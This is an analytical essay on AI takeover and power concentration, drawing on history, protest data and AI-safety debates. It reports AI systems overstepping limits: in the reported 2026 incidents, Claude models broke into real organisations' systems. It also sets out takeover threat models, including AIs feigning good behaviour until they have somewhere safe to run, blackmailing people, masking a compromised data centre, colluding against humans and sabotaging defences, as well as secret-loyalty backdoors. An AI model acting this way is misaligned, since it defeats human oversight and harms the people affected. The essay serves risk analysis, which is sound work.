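In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan introduced *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same underlying model. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes it as a framework for analysing the harm to society when decisions become correlated. Suppose ten employers judge applicants independently, and each wrongly rejects 30% of good ones. The chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is about six in a million. If they all buy the same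 screening program, and it wrongly rejects only 20% of good applicants, each employer makes better decisions, but all ten reject the same fifth of good applicants.

Chin and colleagues extend this worry to civilisation as a whole. They cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied 88% of the market for connecting business software to language models. They argue that if people hand important decisions to a few similar models trained on overlapping data, mistakes that used to vary from person to person will be replaced by ones the models share. They compare this to relying on a single crop that one blight can destroy.

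However, the 88% figure describes spending in one market and doesn't show how many important decisions the models make. Chin and colleagues also mention a run of failures in Amazon's online shop in March 2026, which internal documents linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools caused them. Even if they did, the failures hit only one company and were far from society-wide.

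AI can also add variety. Chin and colleagues give the examples of AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins and so allows new kinds of medical research, and of people who can now write programs without training. On the other hand, AI gives institutions more to respond to, such as cheap fake evidence that courts must spend time and money checking. In Ashby's terms it adds both columns and rows, so its overall effect on control could go either way. (Any loss of human skill would remove columns.)

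### Experiments on ideas and writing

People who use the same AI can produce more similar work. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Lee and Chung in which people invented gifts, toys and new uses for household objects. Raters judged the ideas of those who used ChatGPT more creative, but a later reanalysis found less diversity among them. In the most extreme case, toy design, only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it.

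*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human essay added roughly two to eight times as much to the diversity of the collection as an essay by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. That result is less relevant than it looks because it compares people with a machine writing alone, and most people who use AI still contribute something themselves. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) makes the same criticism of most earlier studies.

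Dong and Yakura (2026) ran a better test in March 2026, described in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. They recruited 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers, and asked each for four metaphors about things like a boring class or a messy room. One group worked without AI. Another received five suggested metaphors from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, before writing. A third wrote their own metaphors and then received suggestions for explaining them.

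Dong and Yakura converted each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar it was to the average of the others on the same topic. A higher score means a less varied collection. When the AI suggested metaphors, the score rose by 0.036 (*p* < 0.001). Among native speakers, the average went from 0.421 to 0.457, a clear but fairly modest change. When the AI helped only with the explanations, the difference was 0.007, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

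So using AI made the ideas more alike only when the AI supplied them. But the wording did converge. When Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors and explanations together, similarity rose by 0.046 in the group that had help only with explanations, and by 0.028 in the group that received suggested metaphors.

A separate panel of 351 people, who didn't know which writers had used AI, rated metaphors from the group that received suggestions as more apt and better explained. Using AI suggestions could therefore spread because it benefits each writer, even though it makes the collection as a whole less varied.

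Replacing the writers entirely with AI reduced diversity further. Dong and Yakura gave three models the backgrounds of their real participants and the same task. The most varied simulated group, produced by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 75.3% of the diversity of the people who worked without AI. Making the models' output more random helped up to a point, but no simulated group became as varied as any of the human groups. Only GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, got past that point, and about one in seven of its words was then gibberish.

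The experiment has limits. Writing a one-line metaphor about a messy room is very different from deciding how a government should respond to a crisis. The writers also worked alone, and their assistant was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so newer assistants might behave differently. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that most research of this kind leaves a person in charge of the task while the AI makes suggestions, so there is less evidence about work in which AI performs most of the steps.

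Some evidence points the other way. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* found that AI agents carrying out empirical research from start to finish used diverse methods but reached consistent results. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants with different specialised roles could expose writers to a wider range of ideas than one general assistant does. Using assistants from different companies may not be enough, however. Dong and Yakura cite research showing that different families of models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions.

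The experiments support the claim that AI can narrow the range of ideas people produce, especially when it supplies the ideas. They give much weaker support to the claim that AI is making humanity easier to defeat, because two governments can describe a crisis in the same words and still respond differently. The resilience argument depends on whether users of the same AI make the same serious mistakes at the same time. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* cites research showing that shared systems can produce correlated errors, but that is far from an estimate of *c* for a whole civilisation.

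### Measuring and reducing shared dependence

Ecology may help with measurement. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from RAND researchers and others, derives three indicators of AI risk from theoretical models of populations and ecosystems, and presents them as illustrations of a method. For the resilience argument, the most useful indicators would track dependence, such as the share of hospitals, banks and power companies that would stop working if one model failed, and how many of them could switch to an alternative within a day.

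Chin and colleagues suggest regulating AI companies somewhat like banks. Since the 2008 financial crisis, international regulators have sorted the most important banks into five categories, with stricter capital requirements in the higher ones, and have kept the top category empty to discourage banks from growing into it. AI companies could face obligations that increase with the number of important services relying on them. Chin and colleagues also recommend helping new competitors enter the market. Both measures would reduce the damage from one company's failure but would do much less about a weakness that all the competing models share.

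## Could a divided humanity stop an AI from taking control?

Conquerors seldom kill everyone, because they can usually stop once people give up. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, based its 2025 reply to the RAND study on this fact. In May 1940 German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.013% of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. If an AI could take control of the world by killing a similarly small share of people, humanity's numbers and spread might save billions of lives without stopping the takeover.

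The percentage makes conquest look too easy. German troops had invaded four days earlier and already held part of the city, and Britain endured far heavier bombing that winter without surrendering. Most Dutch people could also expect to survive an occupation, so they had a reason to stop fighting that people facing extermination wouldn't have. But surrender gave the occupiers the control they later used to deport and murder about three-quarters of the country's Jews. The occupation ended because armies arrived from outside, and if one AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside armies to end its rule.

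RAND's findings concern only extinction, so none of this refutes them. But to take control, an AI would only have to leave people unable or unwilling to resist, and the Observatory suggested it might do much of this by hiring people or manipulating their beliefs.

### Small forces and large empires

In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, rejects as simplistic the idea that a conqueror needs more power than the rest of the world combined. He offers three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and ruled it two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor and took over Peru with even fewer men. Afonso de Albuquerque fought opponents whose weapons were much like his own and seized ports that gave Portugal a grip on the Indian Ocean's trade.

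Guns, horses and steel armour helped the invaders in the Americas, but Kokotajlo doubts that they were enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they wouldn't have conquered Mexico. He attributes the rest of the advantage to strategy and diplomacy, and thinks the invaders were better at these mainly because they had practised. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts along the African coast for a century.

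Above all, the invaders exploited local conflicts. Kokotajlo estimates that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state that had been at war with the Aztecs for generations. The invaders' own conflicts did them surprisingly little harm. Cortés was defying his superiors and had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war.

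This is a problem for the argument from resilience, which counts political variety among humanity's protections. In Mexico, Cortés was able to raise an army because of it. Kokotajlo sees a parallel with AI, arguing that a war between humans and robots is less likely than one between people who have AI advisers and people who don't. In his scenario, the people with advisers win, but by the end the advisers are giving the orders and have loyal humans to put down rebellions.

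The most common objection is that disease was mainly responsible for the conquests. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a new emperor and a large part of the population, and an epidemic had probably set off the civil war that Pizarro found among the Inca. Kokotajlo replies that disease didn't help Afonso. He adds that even if it destroyed 90% of the American empires' strength, the lesson would hold in a weaker form, with a force beating an opponent 1,000 times its size instead of 10,000 times. This calculation holds only if strength falls in proportion to population. One critic pointed out that a state that has lost nine people in ten, including most of its commanders, may be unable to act as a state. Kokotajlo later read several histories of the conquests and says his overall opinion has not changed.

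The native allies are a bigger problem for him than disease. If they supplied 98% of the army, it's odd to say that 500 Spaniards conquered an empire. It was closer to a revolt by the empire's enemies, and the Spaniards managed to take over its leadership. The Spanish sources encourage the more heroic version because, as Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, they present the conquest as a just war and belittle the native population. This objection changes the warning but doesn't remove it, because a small party with little force of its own still came out on top of a coalition that had done nearly all the fighting.

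Conquest also continued long after the famous victories. An independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572, about forty years after Pizarro captured the emperor, and the last Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. Remote people resisted for generations, as Marcus might have predicted, but they did not win back the centre and eventually lost the remote places too.

It is hard to say how often such gambles succeed. Kokotajlo argues that the successes were not luck because there were few failures, but some of those failures were severe. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force that tried to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. Japan faced much stronger Western powers in the 1850s and kept its independence by copying their industry and weapons, though its own government fell in the process. It had years to do this, and foreigners were willing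 to sell it what it lacked. These precedents show that a small force can take over a much larger society, and suggest that the larger society does better if it has time to learn.

### A very large population of copies

The force behind an AI takeover might not even be small. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. He defines "defeat" as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

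Karnofsky's calculation starts from the fact that creating an AI model takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first AI able to do roughly any job a person can do remotely takes 10³⁰ basic arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years of work

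The computing power used to create one such AI could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more efficiently, until there were billions of them.

The inputs are guesses from a 2020 report on how much computing human-level AI might need, and Karnofsky chose figures that fit human-level AI arriving early, around 2036. But his conclusion would hold even if these figures were far off. If each copy needed ten times as much computing as he assumes, there would still be 32 million copies, more than the number of soldiers in all the world's armies.

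But a headcount is a poor measure of power. Three hundred million AIs doing desk work, with no factories, would still have to wait for deliveries and experiments. Copies of one model also share its flaws, so the formula for common-cause failure applies to them. People who held a single copy could test it thousands of times and learn how to fool or disable the others. However, copies might agree on what they want much more easily than humans do.

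Karnofsky doubts that people could stop hostile AIs by switching off their computers, because he expects the AIs to behave well until they have somewhere safe to run. They could persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting servers and land on their behalf, or make a deal with a government. They could also break into a company's systems and make its data centre appear to be working normally. He compares this to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid isolated attacks that would fail and wait until they see a chance of winning together. For the same reason, he doesn't expect warning signs to be enough.

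Restricting the number of AIs would help less than it seems, because computers would still be available to rent everywhere. One escaped copy could rent a few, earn some money and use it to run more copies of itself.

Like RAND, Karnofsky sets aside the question of motive. He asks what would happen if many AIs worked together to overthrow humanity, and his answer is fairly convincing. But most of the argument depends on how likely the AIs are to work together, which is a separate question.

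### Would the defenders have AI too?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks that stories of AI takeover wrongly assume an imbalance like the one in Mexico, where only one side had guns. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI in that scenario gains godlike powers by 2030 while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second strongest can surely install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

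Buterin goes through the weapons in turn. For airborne disease, he guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant tests by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together these give a factor of 18, which he concludes would stop even measles from spreading. A person with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a factor of 18 would be just enough to bring that down to one or fewer. A factor of 10, the lower end of his range, would not be enough. The factor of 18 also depends on nearly everyone adopting all three measures and on their effects not overlapping.

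Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about hacking than most experts. He argues that an attacker who alone has a powerful bug-finding AI will find plenty of bugs, but if everybody has one, programmers can run it before they release their software and leave the attacker nothing to find. His main evidence is a trend of falling error rates in the best code, which is weak because it comes from an AI-generated survey. His neater argument is that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, then superintelligence is much less powerful than the people predicting it suppose.

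Buterin wants to counter persuasion by giving everyone an AI on their own device that works only for them and warns them of attempts to manipulate them. He concedes that universal adoption would be slow, but thinks protecting the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions might be enough.

Buterin argues that if an attack would probably fail at least in part, an AI that already has a strong position has a reason not to try it. These defences wouldn't give humans an easy victory, and he doesn't claim they would. They work only if local authorities run the world's physical security, the leading AI can't hack all of them at once, and it doesn't control what people read so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. He accepts that the first condition could easily fail, for instance if every government bought its security systems from the same firm.

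For the same reason, Buterin favours protection that works without a central commander. He calls this armouring the sheep rather than hunting down all the wolves. A world government with universal surveillance might catch more attackers, but an AI that captured the surveillance system could use it to take control. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objects that armour is sometimes impractical. Societies rely on police to deal with murder, for example, because they can't put everyone in body armour. He thinks the most powerful AIs at any time must be trustworthy, although he agrees with Buterin that building one supreme AI is a bad plan.

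### How fast the leader pulls away

Buterin's defence works only if the second-best AI is nearly as good as the best. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said this depends on how AI ability grows. Suppose one company is always six months behind another. If ability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the ratio grows. In a simple example, ability is proportional to 1/(T − t), which would reach infinity at date T. The leader is then 1 + 6/(T − t) times as capable, with time measured in months. That is 1.25 times two years before T, and seven times a month before. (No real process reaches infinity, but a long stretch of such growth would be enough to open a large gap.) In Buterin's worst case, a single discovery puts one developer so far ahead that it makes all the later discoveries first.

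Kokotajlo believes a six-month lead would probably be decisive. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI safe would set a company back by more than three months. Tom Davidson, who also researches AI takeoff, replied that physical things take time to build. If an AI needs several years to roll out new infrastructure and weapons, a rival six months behind can catch up before they are ready.

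Davidson's point is persuasive for a takeover that depends on factories or robots, but weaker for one that depends on hacking or persuasion, where the leader could act within days. The point also applies to defenders, since air filters and secure hardware are physical too. And people generally don't install defences until something has gone wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the same argument, asked why, if defence is supposed to keep ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots encourage.

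Speed matters much less to Karnofsky's argument, at least at first. In his main scenario, humans themselves build the huge population of AIs over years because it is profitable. The rival AIs that Buterin counts on as defenders would be part of that population.

### Whose side would the other AIs be on?

Karnofsky therefore doubts that a balance of power among AIs would protect people. He says that if AIs in general have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate, the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs against the total strength of humans. Abram Demski, replying to Buterin, argued that the best AIs in *AI 2027* belong to one coalition and are also the ones people would ask to design defensive technology, so they could design bad defences. Demski doubts that more companies would help much, because they would all train their models with similar methods on similar data,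 which is another case of the common-cause problem.

But misaligned AIs might not cooperate, since their goals could differ from one another's as well as from humans'. Lukas Finnveden thinks they would probably join forces to overthrow humanity and then divide the spoils. Another participant in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post replied that an AI might do better by changing sides. If three AIs shared the world equally, each would get a third, but one that helped humans against the other two might bargain for 80%. If the conspiracy would certainly succeed without a betrayal, an AI can expect to get more by changing sides when its chance of winning with the humans is above about 42%, because 42% of 80% is about a third.

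Humans can't enforce this bargain. Thane Ruthenis pointed out that a superintelligence could break its promise as soon as it no longer needed human help, and that it might rig any tool it supplied for checking its honesty. Cortés's allies had a similar problem, although Tlaxcala kept some privileges under Spanish rule. Still, even an unreliable AI may be able to ruin a conspiracy just by exposing the other AIs while humans still control the power supply.

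Humans would also struggle to agree that anything was wrong. Davidson suggested that a company's staff could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive technologies, ask human experts for the same, and investigate if the AI missed something good. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could sponsor plenty of impressive projects and quietly neglect the few that would stop it. Some employees would become suspicious, but they couldn't convince the rest, because neglect looks much like an honest difference of opinion. He compared this with how AI companies can use token gestures to satisfy public pressure to limit their own power. Finnveden thought the comparison too gloomy, because a company united in wanting the defences would have far more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over a company.

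That seems right, and it means unity among the people closest to the AI matters more than unity across humanity. Davidson's test could be very useful to an organisation that already distrusted its model, but an organisation that trusted its model would probably never run it.

### Who would keep the lights on?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, argue that a hostile AI could not get far without people noticing. Before AI could do without human workers, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and building data centres, along with everything that connects them. Each major step would take a long time and give people a chance to intervene. They add that robotics advances much more slowly than software. In the meantime, an intelligent machine would recognise that it depended on humanity and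 want to preserve it, much as humans have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen.

Like RAND's point about maintenance, this counts against extinction in the near future, but much less against takeover, because rulers often depend on the people they rule. The Spaniards relied on the peoples they conquered for food, soldiers and silver, so they had a strong reason to keep a workforce alive. An AI that needs miners and electricians likewise has a reason to control them.

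Countries might also recognize a checkpoint and still pass it, because no single purchase of robots hands over control, and a country that refuses to automate may lose business to one that doesn't. Richards and colleagues make a stronger case about autonomous weapons of mass destruction, which they say should cause alarm whether or not superintelligence is possible.

According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin defines artificial general intelligence as AI that, given robot bodies, could continue civilisation if every human suddenly disappeared. Until machines can do that, an AI would have to keep at least some people working for it, and those people could refuse.

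### Strikes and mutinies

Refusal has often worked against human rulers. Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance* recounts how the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that the nonviolent ones succeeded far more often. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extends the count to 2019. It covers mass campaigns to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede, and counts a campaign as successful if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak. Among the 565 campaigns that had ended, nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones.

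| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Success since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

People choose their methods partly according to their chances, so nonviolent campaigns may do better than violent ones in part because they face easier opponents. Chenoweth reports that they still do much better after allowing for the type of regime, its military strength and how harshly it represses people.

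Chenoweth argues that nonviolent campaigns work because rulers depend on other people's cooperation, and those people can withdraw it. A large movement draws in people from many parts of society, including relatives and colleagues of those who keep the government running. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot demonstrators. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and sanctions led many white business owners to support the campaign against apartheid. During Sudan's revolution in 2019, professional associations and unions stopped cooperating with the regime.

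About 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, roughly twice the rate since 2010. Governments may have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. Peace Science Digest reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met with some lethal violence, up from 80% before. But Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. The average campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3% since 2010. Movements have also come to rely too much on demonstrations, which are quicker to organise than general strikes but do less to stop a country from functioning.

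Strikes could be very effective against an AI that still needed human workers. Most of the world's advanced chips come from a small number of factories, so a few thousand technicians might have more power over such an AI than millions of marchers. But the technicians would also be easier to bribe, threaten or replace than a whole population, and they would have to know whom they were working for. A strike against al-Bashir, Sudan's president, had a clear target, but people can't withdraw their labour from an AI that acts through front companies or through managers who trust it.

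Once machines could do the fighting and the repairs, the mechanism that Chenoweth describes would barely work. Protesters can't shame a drone, which has no relatives among them, and a general strike would deprive only the strikers. The same would be true against a human ruler with a machine army. People could still fight, but only 8% of violent campaigns have succeeded since 2010, even against opponents with human weaknesses. Chenoweth's data therefore support acting while human labour is still necessary. They provide little evidence about anyone's prospects afterwards, since no campaign between 1900 and 2019 faced an opponent that could do without people.

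The remaining possibility is that some of the AIs might refuse to take part. Recent incidents give a little evidence about whether models stop when a task turns out to be harmful.

### What AI systems did in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were meant to be simulations but had been left connected to the internet by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. Anthropic judged that the model had disregarded strong evidence that its targets were real. An unreleased research model did stop its attack when it identified its target as real, the closest any of these incidents came to a soldier refusing an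 order. But when Anthropic reran the situation, the model usually continued the attack.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body.

The four incidents do not closely resemble the takeover that Karnofsky describes. Anthropic found no cooperation between AIs, no attempt to hide and no aim beyond finishing the exercise. The incidents are more relevant to Buterin's hopes for defence, because a model that breaks into a company by mistake shows how weak ordinary defences still are. They are also evidence against relying on a model's own judgement to restrain it.

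METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to safeguards or to the models' training. If they are right, people are safe from takeover now mostly because no AI can carry one out, and that protection weakens as models become more capable.

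It may also shrink faster than before if AI speeds up its own development, which is what would make a six-month lead decisive. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe by this route as well, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

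## Could a small group use AI to make its rule permanent?

A ruler whose soldiers and workers were machines would have little to fear from strikes, but most overthrown autocrats have lost power to people inside their own governments. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as officers and ministers removed 205 of them, popular uprisings removed 32, and foreign intervention removed 16. A group that wanted to rule permanently would have to deal with all these threats and with the deaths of its own members.

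Removing an autocrat doesn't necessarily free anyone. Geddes, Wright and Frantz compiled data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*. When an autocrat loses power, an elected government may follow, a colleague may take over, or a different group may set up a new autocracy. About half of all regime changes are from one autocracy to another. A country can therefore stay unfree for a very long time even if no single group rules permanently.

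### Why autocracies end

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether tyranny could last indefinitely. Totalitarian regimes try to remake how people think and live, and they are much rarer than ordinary dictatorships. The main ones did not last long, and Caplan wanted to know whether this was inherent to totalitarianism or just luck.

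Caplan thinks the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended largely by luck. Nazi Germany fell only to foreign armies, and Hitler faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Economic failure did not bring down their systems either. Communist rule was very secure while millions starved, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. The reforms came from new leaders. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that got out of hand. Caplan concludes that succession was the weak point. He thinks the Soviet leadership could have avoided the collapse by considering only hardliners for the top job in 1985.

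Data on dictators in general seem to contradict this. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) describes a study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when leaders left in other ways. According to Good Authority, a political science site, coups occurred in 6% of cases in the year a leader died in office, and in 32% when autocrats left in other ways. Dictatorships built around one leader, called personalist, are somewhat more fragile, but Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) gives a survival rate of about 80% even for them.

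Part of the gap probably reflects which leaders die in office. A dictator who dies naturally has usually dealt with any rivals already, whereas a coup shows that the regime was in trouble. The two findings also concern different things. A leader's death seldom ends a regime, but a series of successions can change its goals. By this measure, the Soviet regime survived Stalin's death, because the Communist Party was still in charge a year later, and it stayed in power until 1991. But the party killed far fewer people after Stalin than under him.

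AI might help a regime prevent that. Caplan argued that better surveillance of the public would add little, because the real danger was the secret sceptic inside the party, and he imagined brain scans or genetic tests to find such people. A language model that read every official's messages might also find some of them, and it wouldn't have to be very accurate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 senior officials are secret reformers, and the model correctly classifies 90% of each group. It would flag 9 reformers and 99 loyal officials. A ruler willing to dismiss all 108 to get rid of the 9 reformers might still find the test useful. The model would miss anyone who became a reformer only after reaching the top.

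Elites also split over money, promotion and fear. Military regimes lose their leaders more often than other autocracies do, mostly because fellow officers oust them, and juntas facing an economic crisis or active popular opposition often negotiate their withdrawal from government. If AI did more of the work, a ruler would need fewer generals and ministers and so would have fewer potential rivals, but each one who remained would control more. For example, a security chief who could change the instructions of the whole army's software might be more dangerous to the ruler than a large group of ordinary generals.

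For a small group trying to keep power, soldiers who refuse orders are the easiest problem to solve with AI. In August 1991, hardliners detained Gorbachev and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Autonomous weapons would have attacked unless someone had designed them not to.

The effect on economic failure is harder to predict. AI could make a government less dependent on its people's skill and goodwill, much as oil revenue does for some governments. It might also help with a weakness Caplan describes in totalitarian regimes, where people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI has no family to protect and could report the truth, but a regime that trains its AI to agree with official doctrine would lose much of this advantage.

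### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best measurements of AI's effect on political control come from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news records of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly 3 million government contracts. They used the contracts to identify purchases of facial-recognition AI by the police and other public security agencies.

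They first tested whether unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, leads to purchases. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest than at other times, which suggests that officials were mostly reacting to the unrest.

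It is harder to tell whether the technology then prevented unrest. The police buy most of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison between places could make facial recognition look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but doesn't depend on how many cameras the police own. They predicted unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They then compared how strongly places with more and less facial recognition responded to similar conditions.

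In a place with an average amount of facial recognition technology, a one-standard-deviation rise in weather that favoured unrest was associated with about 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. An extra standard deviation of the technology reduced that response by 0.23, or about a quarter. Where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the response fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools didn't either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect more competent local government.

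The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 50%.

Two other findings bear on whether such control could last. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and more of the new recruits took desk jobs, a modest example of AI replacing the people a government relies on. The companies that won contracts after unrest produced about 10 more software products within two years, an increase of nearly half, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on repression was helping to fund better technology, including some for ordinary commercial customers.

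Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Most of the contracts predate modern chatbots, and the events the researchers counted were local, so preventing them falls far short of making a regime permanent. If Caplan is right, ordinary dissent was never the main danger to this kind of government.

Technology has helped protesters too. Caplan mentions critics of Orwell who pointed to the fax machines and photocopiers that people behind the Iron Curtain used to learn about the outside world and organise. Beraja and colleagues cite research showing that social media has supported protest movements in many countries. AI could help citizens translate foreign news, plan a campaign or find contradictions in official statistics. Unlike a photocopier, however, a chatbot usually runs on a company's computers, and a government can demand the records.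 Models that people run on their own machines avoid this problem, so access to them may matter a good deal to future dissidents.

### Taking power with fewer people

A group has to take power before it can make its rule permanent. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize it in an established democracy. They are referring to future systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

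The argument starts from rulers' dependence on other people, which is why strikes and mutinies can work. If AI did the jobs of soldiers and civil servants, whoever controlled it would no longer need their consent. A president might cite efficiency or national security to insist that the systems running the army obey the president personally. The president could then have them fire on a crowd without having to persuade a colonel to do it.

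A plotter could also give an AI a *secret loyalty*. An executive at an AI company might train a model to serve customers normally until the executive told it to do otherwise. If the armed forces bought that model to run their weapons, they would unknowingly give the executive control of those weapons. The loyalty could outlast the model if companies used the model to help build its successor, because it could secretly train the successor to share the loyalty.

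The remaining danger is exclusive access. If one AI project pulled far enough ahead, a few of its leaders could have AI systems equivalent to thousands of brilliant strategists and hackers while everyone else had none. Davidson and colleagues think they could use these systems to gain power step by step until they could stage a coup.

Needing fewer people also makes a plot easier to keep secret. Suppose each human helper has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. With 100 helpers, the plot stays secret only 13% of the time, but with five helpers it stays secret 90% of the time. A thousand copies of one obedient model are closer to a single accomplice than to a thousand, because they would probably all keep the secret or all be willing to reveal it. (They would also leave computer logs, which an investigator might find easier to interpret than a general's silence.)

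In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), Davidson described three routes to power. Plotters could turn an existing army against the government, a private group could build its own force of AI-controlled weapons, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

Elected leaders have often done that without AI. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which uses ratings by thousands of experts for the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74% of people lived in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005, and 44 countries were becoming more autocratic, up from 12. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy on this measure for the first time in over 50 years. Its score fell by 24% in one year, although the ratings for its elections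 remained stable, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*.

A few very large countries strongly influence the population-weighted figures. Democracy is back to its 1978 level for the average person, but only to its 1995 level for the average country, where it has fallen just 10% from its 2012 peak. Countries can also recover. Nord and colleagues report that 70% of autocracies that start to democratise succeed, though those that start are presumably the most promising cases. We can't tell from the ratings how much AI contributed to these changes, but they show that checks on power can weaken quickly while human officials still run everything.

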